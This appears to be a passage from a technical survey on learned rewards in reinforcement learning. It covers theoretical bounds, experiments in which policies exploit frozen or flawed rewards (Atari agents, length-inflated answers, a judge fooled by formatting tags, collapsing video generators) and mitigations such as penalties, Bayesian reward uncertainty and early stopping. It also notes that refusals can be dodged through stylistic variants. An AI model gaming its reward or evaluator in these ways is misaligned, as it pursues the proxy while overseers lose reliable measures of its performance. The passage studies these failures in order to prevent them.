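Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a general bound. The distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

The range of returns is the gap between the best and the worst policy. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the part of the formula before the smallest probability is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71. It reaches this maximum for a robot that faces the same choice of routes every day. With L = 1, which rules out only the worst policy, the formula then requires an average error below 0.0042 in the park's units. The exact threshold is 0.006, which is larger by a factor of √2, so the general bound could be improved by at most that factor.

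The guarantee is hard to use because it depends on the probability of the rarest combination of square and move in the data. A park with 100 squares and four moves has 400 combinations, so the rarest makes up at most 0.25% of the data, even if someone drives the robot through all of them equally often. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would then require an average error below about 0.018% of the range. With a million combinations, the error would have to be less than a ten-millionth of the range. A careful gardener's demonstrations don't meet the theorem's condition, because they never include the flower bed.

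The other results start from a fixed ε and L. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. Raising the true reward to its maximum on all of those pairs keeps the average error below ε, because the error on each pair is at most the full range of the reward and the pairs make up less than ε of the data. The bad policy is optimal for this altered reward because it collects the maximum at every step.

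More balanced data can't always prevent this. If a hundred bad policies have no visited pairs in common, the pairs visited by at least one of them make up 1% or less of the data. When ε is 1%, every data distribution is therefore unsafe. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give the same harmful answer in many languages and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and no dataset can give much weight to each of them.

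For small problems, Fluri and colleagues showed that a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. In the park, the inequality that matters requires the flower bed's share of the data to exceed ε. The learned reward had an average error of 0.117% of the range, and the flower bed's share was 0.1%. Raising that share to 0.12% would have been enough, because a reward with the same average error could then overrate the flowers by at most 5.8. Adding a few examples of a rare disaster can therefore help more than lowering the average error. But engineers need the true reward to write down these inequalities, so in practice they can check them only for toy problems.

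### What a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour changes

Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. Training on expert text used the same penalty, with a weight β, and the best policy is again proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). In the park, with the shares in the data as the reference policy, the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Crossings through the flowers | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
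|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 1.17 | −0.16 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.97 | −4.84 |

With a strong penalty, training on the faulty reward improves the robot's behaviour. As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls sharply. An engineer who can see only the learned reward would choose the setting in the last row.

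Fluri and colleagues proved a guarantee that corresponds to the rows where training helps. It applies if the data cover every state and action, and the reference policy isn't already the best one under the true reward and the penalty. Under these conditions, a low enough error ensures that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. As before, the required error may be too low to achieve.

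The penalty doesn't remove the danger when the error limit is fixed. Suppose the learned reward for the flower bed is 10 instead of 2. The average error is then 0.015, still only 0.25% of the range, yet even with β = 1 the robot goes through the flowers on 91% of crossings. Fluri and colleagues proved that this can happen at any penalty strength if the worst policy's behavior has a low enough probability in the data, because some reward within the error limit will then outweigh the penalty.

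Fluri and colleagues extended the result to the standard way of training language models on human comparisons. In that method, people compare answers sampled from the reference model, engineers fit a reward to the comparisons, and the model trains on this reward with the kind of penalty described above. The result applies if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is very unlikely to give. They expect this to be common, since a language model puts most of its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

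*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) later showed more directly how regret depends on the data. It bounds the regret of training with such a penalty in terms of the variance of the reward's error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. This factor measures how well those data cover a range of policies between the one the learned reward produces and the one the true reward would produce. If rewards are bounded, the error is bounded too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. In the park, the corresponding factor was the thousandfold rise in the flower bed's share.

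All the negative results describe the worst case. In a summary, Fluri acknowledges that neural networks often do better, and leaves open how many real failures arise this way. A network trained on many examples of damaged lawns might correctly predict that damaged flowers are bad too. Only experiments can show how often real learned rewards contain mistakes that a policy will exploit.

### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

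Christiano and colleagues (2017) reported a failure in Pong with a reward fitted only to comparisons from the start of training. The next year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early and unusually broad test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, training agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An expert game tester first recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them. An annotator then watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.

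A neural network learned the reward from these comparisons, on the assumption that a clip's chance of being preferred is proportional to exp(total reward in the clip). Maximum entropy IRL makes a similar assumption about trajectories. Some versions also trained the reward on the demonstrations, by automatically ranking clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play.

Training lasted 50 million steps, in 500 rounds. In each round the agent trained with the current reward, the annotator compared some of the agent's new clips, and the reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the first round. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score, so Ibarz and colleagues could check the learned reward against the true one.

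While the reward was still being updated, the method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. The demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and comparisons alone produced no progress.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward network from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The frozen reward did not lead to significantly better performance in any game, even though the new agent had a fully trained reward from the first step, while the original agents had started with one fitted to far fewer comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, performance was much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted.

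A reward network's fit to the comparisons did not predict these failures. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss was fairly close to the lowest possible value. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the learned reward tracked the score well and agents played better than people. Enduro awards points continuously, so the network failed to distinguish many nearly identical clips, but it still learned that crashes were bad. Points are rare in the other two games, so most pairs of clips contained none, and a network can fit those pairs without learning much about the game.

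Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. The learned reward generally matched the true one better over 1,000 steps than over 25. If the network rewards the agent slightly before it scores, for example as it approaches an object worth points, the agent might approach and retreat indefinitely without picking the object up. Comparisons also provide little information about the size of a reward, since a choice between 10 and 11 points produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100.

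While the reward model was still being updated, the annotator could mark down such tricks once they became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With online updates, the score sometimes fell temporarily before recovering, even as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes.

The experiment changed two things at once, since it fixed the reward and also trained new agents from scratch. Other relearning tests have shown that a reward can work poorly for training a new policy even if it suits the policy it was trained with. That could explain why an agent never learns to score, but not why the score fell as the predicted reward rose, which is a clear sign of exploitation.

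Freezing the reward did not cause this kind of collapse in the other six games. Online learning can't help if the annotator favours the wrong behaviour. The human annotators in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit on the restart.

### Longer answers, apologies and oysters

The Atari rewards relied heavily on comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues, who compared freezing a reward with refitting it, used demonstrations alone. Their reward came from a simple classifier that separated the demonstration answers from the policy's answers. It used eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five measures of topic, and length. Freezing it did the most harm when training started from a clone of the demonstrations:

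| Starting from the cloned model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length early in training (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
| Average length at the end | 1,480 | 648 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. Training on the frozen reward also left the model well below the clone's win rate of 79.0%. By the end, the frozen classifier scored a demonstration as more expert than one of the model's long answers only about 8% of the time.

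The classifier's weights showed that the failure came from a large positive weight on length. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one, at 83.7% against 84.6%. The failure also depended on the starting point. When training began from the original model instead of the clone, answers did not get much longer and the gap was smaller, at 67.0% against 72.1%. An engineer can find and remove a faulty feature from a list of eight named ones, but a neural network that reads the whole answer has no such list to inspect.

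*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a frozen reward model gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge. They gave the judge written instructions rather than fitting it to data. The instructions told it, among other things, that the real abstracts were biomedical, and asked it to pick the real abstract from a pair. The model earned a reward of 1 whenever the judge picked its abstract. The reward rose steadily, but at the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters.

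When the judge kept training on real abstracts and the generator's latest output, nearly all the generated abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start. This judge was also a different model and gave graded scores instead of 0 or 1, so freezing the other judge may not explain the whole difference.

### Exploitation alongside real progress

In these examples, checking the true performance would have revealed the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a failure that such a check can miss. It tested reward models that score a robot from camera images and a written instruction. After training on one of them, Robometer, a robot arm succeeded at opening a drawer 10.2 percentage points more often, but it had also learned to act on the wrong object. The same effect appeared with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

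A policy can exploit a fixed reward model even when the model scores successes higher than failures, because training favours any behaviour that scores above the policy's current average. Suppose a robot is learning to open a drawer, and the reward model gives 1 for a success, 0.6 for acting on the wrong object and 0 for any other failure. If the robot's current average is 0.36, training will at first make both successes and wrong-object attempts more common, and other failures less common. The success rate rises, but the robot also acts on the wrong object more often, which could be worse than leaving the drawer closed.

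### A video generator that left its reward behind

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a policy can move beyond the data used to train its reward model. Their policy was a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. The reward model scored partly finished videos in the generator's compressed format, which takes much less computation than producing full images first. They trained the reward model on pairs of videos in which one was preferred, then froze it.

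When they trained the generator on this reward alone, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur at around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues then added an anchor, which meant continuing the generator's original training on real videos alongside the new training. This slowed the damage:

| Measure | Start | 500 updates | 1,000 updates |
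|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Movement in the videos | 68.06 | 54.17 | 27.78 |
| Image quality | 67.91 | 67.07 | 64.23 |
| Score of generated videos | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Score of real videos | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Variety of generated videos relative to real ones | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The learned reward rose as the generated videos became less varied and many of them nearly stopped moving. Su and colleagues also examined the internal features that the reward model uses to score videos. In a run with a fixed reward, the generated videos had formed a cluster separate from the real ones, and only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The cluster lay beyond the highest-scoring real videos, where the reward model had no training data, and the model gave the videos in it uniformly high scores of about 0.9. According to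 Su and colleagues, the generator left the range of the reward model's training data within a few hundred updates.

They suggest that this format makes the problem worse than it is in language models, because a generator can raise the reward by changing a compressed video in tiny continuous amounts, whereas a language model has to change whole tokens. The failure is also hard to notice because nobody normally looks at the half-finished videos.

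Their remedy, CoRe, updates the reward and the generator in turn:

1. Hold the generator fixed and update the reward model ten times. Each update uses a newly generated video and two real ones, one preferred and one of lower quality. The reward model learns to score the preferred video above the other two.
2. Hold the reward model fixed and update the generator once, raising the score of its video only until it matches the score of a preferred real video for the same prompt.

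The lower-quality real video stops the reward model from learning only to tell real videos from generated ones. The generator also keeps its original training as an anchor, and another term pulls the features of its videos towards those of the real ones.

Refitting the reward without these additions was not enough. In two such runs, the movement score rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19. These runs pushed the generator towards a fixed reward score of 0.9, but the refitted reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so it kept pushing the generator even when its videos scored as well as real ones. When Su and colleagues instead used the score of a matching real video as the target, the generator had already reached it on 44% of updates, and the reward pushed it no further on those updates.

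In their main comparison, CoRe averaged 84.05 over six measures of video quality, against 81.38 for the generator before training and 80.60 for training on the fixed reward. Movement rose to 86.72, while image quality fell to 64.40. However, the appendix lists two runs of the full method that averaged about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the generator before training. Movement stayed high in those runs too, so the evidence that CoRe prevents the collapse into still videos is stronger than the evidence that it improves overall quality. Su and colleagues report training each of these variants for only 100 updates beyond a shared starting point, too few to show whether CoRe would still be stable at the point where the simpler refitting runs failed.

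## Limiting the damage while the reward stays fixed

If the gardener has retired and nobody can score new crossings or record more demonstrations, engineers can still track how uncertain the learned reward is, keep the new policy close to behaviour the data covered, or stop training early. Each method depends on a number or an assumption that the demonstrations don't provide.

### Many rewards instead of one

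Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward R a probability in light of the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that the engineers assigned to R before seeing any data. P(D | R) is how probable the recorded actions would be if R were the true reward. Engineers usually assume that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(k Q*(s, a)). Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting as well as possible, and a larger k means a more reliable demonstrator.

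In the fenced park, suppose the weight on crossing a flower bed is either 0 or −10, and the engineers' prior gives these 94% and 6%. Recordings made while the fence is up don't change these figures. The fence then comes down, and the robot has to cross either one flower bed or one patch of grass, which costs 0.83. The bed's average reward is −0.6, so a robot that maximises the average drives over the flowers. A robot that plans for the worst candidate takes the grass. Averaging discards the uncertainty, because planning for the average of many rewards is the same as planning for a single one. (The five averaged networks in the two-room test had this limitation too.)

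Without a fence, ten recorded walkers who all avoided the bed would have raised the probability of −10 from 6% to about 89%. The prior matters most where the demonstrations provide no evidence about the reward, which is also where a fixed reward is most dangerous.

Computing Q* means solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. For an Atari game this takes more than ten hours per candidate, according to Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, draws 100,000 candidates in about five minutes on a laptop. It needs demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better, and works as follows:

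1. Train a network to summarise each game screen as a short list of features. The network practises on tasks that need no reward, such as predicting the next screen, as well as on the rankings. Then freeze it.
2. Add up the features over each demonstration i to get a total, Φᵢ. This happens only once.
3. Make a small random change to the reward weights w, check how well the new weights explain the rankings, and use the result to decide whether to keep the change. Repeat many times.

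The third step uses the same exponential rule as the Atari rewards learned from comparisons, with w·Φᵢ as the total reward of demonstration i.

No policy has to be trained, and checking a policy takes little computation. Engineers run the policy to estimate its average feature totals, multiply these by each sampled weight vector w, and sort the results. The policy scores above the 5th percentile of these results under 95% of the sampled rewards.

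Brown and colleagues tested this bound on policies of known quality. In each game, they took four of these policies from different stages of an agent's training on the true score.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
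| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, never releasing the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator's time limit. It has the highest mean predicted return, probably because many sampled rewards give a small positive value for every step. The problem shows up in the 5th percentile of its predicted return. In Breakout, however, ranking policies by the 5th percentile puts the best one last. The demonstrations scored at most 32 points, so they contain no evidence about whether hitting the upper bricks is good. A policy that never releases the ball even ranks slightly above the weakest of the four trained policies, which had a 5th percentile of 0.5.

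The researchers then ranked one run from each of the last two policies and sampled again. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball. This solved the problem but required new feedback, which the retired gardener can't give. Bayesian REX also depends on the rankings. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal, unranked demonstrations, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX.

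### Reading a finished reward as evidence

Engineers may inherit a reward without the data behind it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating such a reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. They assume only that it leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If φ̃ is the average feature total of that behaviour, then

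P(w | given reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour any w that gives all behaviour a high reward. Z(w) is hard to compute, and one approximation is to pretend the robot saw k demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and run maximum entropy IRL on them. The given reward therefore affects the result only through the behaviour it produces in the original environment. Engineers could interpret a frozen IRL reward this way too, provided it works in the park where they learned it.

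The experiment used a grid with a target, dirt paths and grass. The training maps contained no lava, but 5% of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava sensor, and the designer had given lava an arbitrary weight in the reward, which had no effect in training. A robot that took the reward literally might drive straight across the lava. The inverse-reward-design robot had candidate rewards with many different lava weights, all equally compatible with the training behaviour. It planned for the worst of them and entered lava much less often than the literal robot.

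It also did better in a harder version with no lava sensor, where each square produced 50 noisy measurements. All the methods did poorly when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier instead of the raw measurements, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

The result of worst-case planning can depend on where zero is set, and rewards have no natural zero. If one action's features are all 0, its reward is 0 under every candidate reward function, so a cautious robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average behaviour in training. Measuring them relative to the starting square instead makes an uncertain robot stay where it is.

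The method can't recover a reward outside its set of candidates. A robot that avoids unfamiliar squares will also avoid good ones, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would help. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask the designer to compare candidate rewards, and it did substantially better in new environments. But this again means learning more about the reward rather than keeping it fixed.

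### Penalising changes in action

A different approach is to limit how far the policy moves, using the penalty, weighted by β, for leaving a reference policy. Its standard form measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the reference policy:

maximise: learned return − β × expected Σ γᵗ KL(sₜ)
KL(s) = Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)), summed over the actions a

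Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the penalty's benefits and drawbacks. They trained small language models on school mathematics, with the reward coming from either a fixed rule that checked answers or another language model acting as a judge. Neither reward was learned from demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

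| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Although the judge could see the correct answers, models trained without a KL penalty learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. The rule-based reward was much harder to exploit, and there the smaller model scored about eight points lower with the penalty. The developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

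The last column shows the researchers' alternative, which lets the policy move far from its starting point but penalises steep training gradients. The penalty favours policies whose reward hardly changes when their parameters change slightly, on the theory that errors in a reward often form narrow peaks. The method also beat the KL penalty with reward models fitted to comparisons, with a win rate of 59.2% against 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could backfire if the reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

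### Penalising changes in where the policy goes

The KL penalty compares actions one state at a time, but small differences add up over many steps. If the gardener's policy leaves the path on 1% of squares and the robot's on 5%, the chance of leaving it at least once in 20 squares is 18% for the gardener and 64% for the robot. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found this problem in a simulation of diabetes care in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, to save money, led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

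They therefore penalise changes in occupancy, μ(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state–action pair. They assume that the learned reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the pairs that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. The objective is:

maximise: J(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(π) is the policy's average learned reward per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. The divergence χ² (chi-squared) is the average of μ_π/μ_ref over the new policy's visits, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that any policy that scores higher than the reference policy on this objective also earns more true reward. The proof assumes that the new policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits.

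In the park where one crossing in a thousand went through the flowers, the correlation is 0.70 and λ is 0.18. Always driving through the flowers has a χ² of 999, so the penalty is 5.6 and the score is −3.6. Always taking the path scores 0.86, and the reference policy scores 0.80. The best policy for this objective usually takes the path but drives through the flowers 0.6% of the time. Its true reward is 0.96, up from 0.79.

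That result depends on knowing r. Engineers who tested the reward on a sample without flower crossings would find perfect agreement on the path and the lawn, so they would set r to 1 and λ to 0, which removes the penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations with deliberately flawed rewards. The traffic reward measured average speed instead of commuting time, the pandemic reward ignored the political damage from lockdowns, and the diabetes reward measured the price of insulin instead of health. The table gives median true reward, in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

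| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The occupancy penalty closed more than 80% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. These figures are for the penalty weight that did best on the true reward in each simulation, and engineers normally can't see the true reward. A suitable weight may not even exist, since in many of the runs that Opryshko and colleagues examined, no weight ranked the best policy above both the reference policy and the hack.

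### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but plan directly for the worst reward consistent with it:

max over π, min over R: expected reward of π under R

The minimum runs over every R that has correlation r with the learned reward under the reference policy. It has an exact solution. Rescale the learned reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let m be the new policy's average on that scale. The guaranteed improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

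r m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

For the policy of always taking the path, this guarantees an improvement of at least 0.14 in the park's units, compared with at least 0.10 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The actual improvement is 0.21.

The new method had better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty across traffic, pandemic, diabetes and language-model tasks, and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the language-model task it also had a better worst case than an ensemble of reward models. Liu and colleagues chose r by trying several values and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value.

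The correlation places no limit on rewards for pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there is infinitely bad. In theory the policy should avoid these pairs, but a neural network has to estimate the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, and when that network is poorly trained the policy visits them anyway. Training the network for longer greatly reduced this in some tasks. The reported worst-case returns exclude the trajectories that visited such pairs.

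If the set of possible rewards is too broad, the policy becomes overcautious. Liu and colleagues also tried restricting the set to weighted sums of known features. This improved the worst case within the narrower set, but the advantage shrank when the true reward used a feature missing from the list, as would happen if the true reward depended on ducks and the list had no feature for them.

### Stopping early

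Training on a flawed reward can help before it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies on flawed rewards in thousands of small artificial environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the flawed reward harder. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

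There is a geometric explanation for why training on a learned reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each state–action pair. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Training starts by moving the policy in the direction of the learned reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

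Suppose the engineers know that this angle is at most θ (theta). A step then can't lower the true reward if its direction is within 90° − θ of the learned reward. This leads to a rule for when to stop:

gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the learned reward

With θ = 30°, training stops once the learned return rises at less than half the greatest possible rate. In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

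If the engineers set θ too low, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as never stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward, but experts who can give such judgments could also help correct the reward. The rule also needs the policy's visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

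### When every choice is a guess

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much caution can achieve with a given set of data. Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option x, such as a policy, whose largest possible loss is smallest:

min over x, max over all R that fit the data: loss(R, x)

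The loss that remains is called the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. When the fence comes down and the flower weight could be 0 or −10, crossing the bed could lead to a regret of up to 9.17, while crossing the grass could lead to at most 0.83. The robot can therefore choose the grass without learning what the gardener thinks of flowers.

Now suppose the east gate closes permanently, and parcels have to go to the café or the boathouse. The gardener never delivered to either place. One is worth 10 and the other 0, but the recordings don't show which. Choosing either one risks a regret of 10. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 5, and no policy can guarantee less. A strong penalty for leaving the gardener's old routes makes things worse, because the robot then drives to the closed gate and is certain to lose the 10. If someone at the café said where the parcels should go, the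 robot could avoid any regret.

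## Changing goals and learning from new demonstrations

A learned reward can go out of date because it is based on recordings from particular people in one park at one time. If people keep recording crossings, engineers can refit the reward. How well that works depends on what has changed and how quickly the old recordings lose influence on the estimate.

### Four ways to go out of date

People's goals can change. In the example with three routes over 0, 1 and 2 patches of grass, the walkers averaged 0.5 patches, which gave a fitted weight of −0.83 per patch. Suppose the same walkers later take up picnicking and average 1.5 patches. The example is symmetrical, so the fitted weight becomes +0.83. A robot that maximises the old reward still takes the route without grass, which is worth 0 under the new reward, while the route over two patches is worth 1.67. The robot therefore loses 1.67 on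 every trip.

A few updates would correct this. Suppose engineers start from a weight of −0.83 and take gradient steps of size 0.5, each time using enough new crossings to measure the average of 1.5 accurately. The first update moves the weight to −0.33 and the second to +0.03, so the robot then switches to the grass. After ten updates, the weight is 0.77.

The robot may also start serving different people, even though nobody's goals have changed. If half of them have a weight of +0.83 and half have a weight of −0.83, they average 1 patch per crossing, so refitting one reward to all of them gives a weight of 0, which suits neither group.

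New options can also appear. If a café opens beside the lawn, the weight on grass is still correct, but the recordings contain no evidence about what weight to give the café.

Finally, a feature can stop tracking what people care about. Perhaps the walkers always liked the shade on the lawns but cared more about keeping their shoes dry, and the lawns were muddy. Once the council drains the lawns, the walkers average 1.5 patches, although their preferences haven't changed.

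Route recordings alone can't show whether people started walking on the lawns because the lawns were drained or because they came to like grass. If the drains block, people who dislike mud will go back to the path, but a robot with a weight of +0.83 on grass will drive through the mud. Engineers could avoid this by including mud as a separate feature. Recordings can also change because the walkers are still learning their way around, or because the robot has changed what they like.

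### Refitting as recordings arrive

An engineer could refit the reward to all the recordings whenever a new one comes in, but this gets slower as the recordings accumulate. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes incremental IRL, a procedure that takes less computation and works in sessions. Each session revises the previous estimate of the reward, using a model of the environment and the recordings made since the last session.

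Their own method extends maximum entropy IRL. The weights depend on the recordings only through the demonstrators' feature average, so a session can update that average and throw the old recordings away:

new average = (N_old × old average + N_new × average of new recordings) / (N_old + N_new)

The search for the best weights then starts from the previous weights instead of random ones. If a camera misses part of a trajectory, the method fills the gap with movements that are likely under the current reward.

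Arora and colleagues tested the incremental method on a simulated robot that watches two guards patrol a hallway and has to reach a goal without being seen. The robot infers what each guard prefers, uses that to predict their movements, and decides when to go. The incremental method ended up about as accurate as refitting from scratch to all the data, in as little as a quarter of the time. Speed mattered because every run had a time limit. When the robot could see the guards throughout, it reached the goal undetected in about 65% of runs with the incremental method and in no more than 40% with refitting from scratch. Only 10% of the from-scratch runs timed out under those conditions, so speed doesn't explain the whole gap.

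They also proved a guarantee about fit. With K features and N fully observed trajectories, the log-likelihood of the fitted weights falls short of that of the true weights by more than ε with a probability of at most

2K exp(−N ε² (1 − γ)² / 2K²)

With six features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a shortfall of 1, a probability of 5% requires about 39,000 trajectories in the worst case.

The guards' preferences never changed in the experiment, and the proof assumes a single true reward. If preferences change, the update formula adapts slowly because it counts every recording equally, however old. After 1,000 crossings averaging 0.5 patches, another 100 averaging 1.5 raise the overall average only to 0.59 and the weight to −0.66. The weight turns positive only after more than 1,000 new crossings. By then, a robot that makes one trip per recorded crossing has lost about 1,670.

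### Updating before the trip is over

Sometimes even waiting for one complete recording takes too long. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of working out where a gunman in a building is heading, so that rescuers can move people out of the way. Their algorithm, MERIT-IRL, updates the reward after every move:

1. Improve the policy by one step on the current reward.
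2. Let the policy finish the trip from the person's current position, and join this to the part already observed.
3. Let the policy make a complete trip of its own from the person's starting point.
4. Adjust the reward to favour the joined trip over the policy's own trip, while pulling it towards a prior estimate learned from related tasks.

A simpler method would compare only the observed part of the trip with an equally long piece of the policy's own trip. That treats the current position as the end of the trip, so a walker halfway across a lawn on the way to the bandstand would seem to value the grass itself. Simulating the rest of the trip lets the algorithm account for where the walker may be going after crossing the lawn.

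Liu and Zhu tested the algorithm on a simulated running robot that had to hold a target speed, and on simulated investors with different tolerances for risk who traded 30 real stocks at 2021 prices. The table shows the learned policy's average total reward after the algorithm had received the whole trajectory.

| Method | Running | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −181.5 | 403.2 |
| Fitted to the complete trajectory, with the prior | −208.7 | 390.3 |
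| MERIT-IRL | −214.6 | 386.7 |
| MERIT-IRL without the prior | −386.8 | 256.8 |
| Observed part only, with the prior | −548.2 | 192.5 |

MERIT-IRL came close to the demonstrator after 40% of the running trajectory and less than 60% of the trading year. Without the prior, it needed more than 90% of the running trajectory. In a simulated version of the gunman example, the learned policy always reached the right destination once the algorithm had seen 80 of the 140 moves.

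Much of this speed comes from the prior, and the test goals were similar to those it was trained on. For the running robot, Liu and Zhu trained the prior on 50 tasks with target speeds between 0 and 3, then tested on speeds between 1.5 and 2. The prior would be less helpful for a person with an unusual goal.

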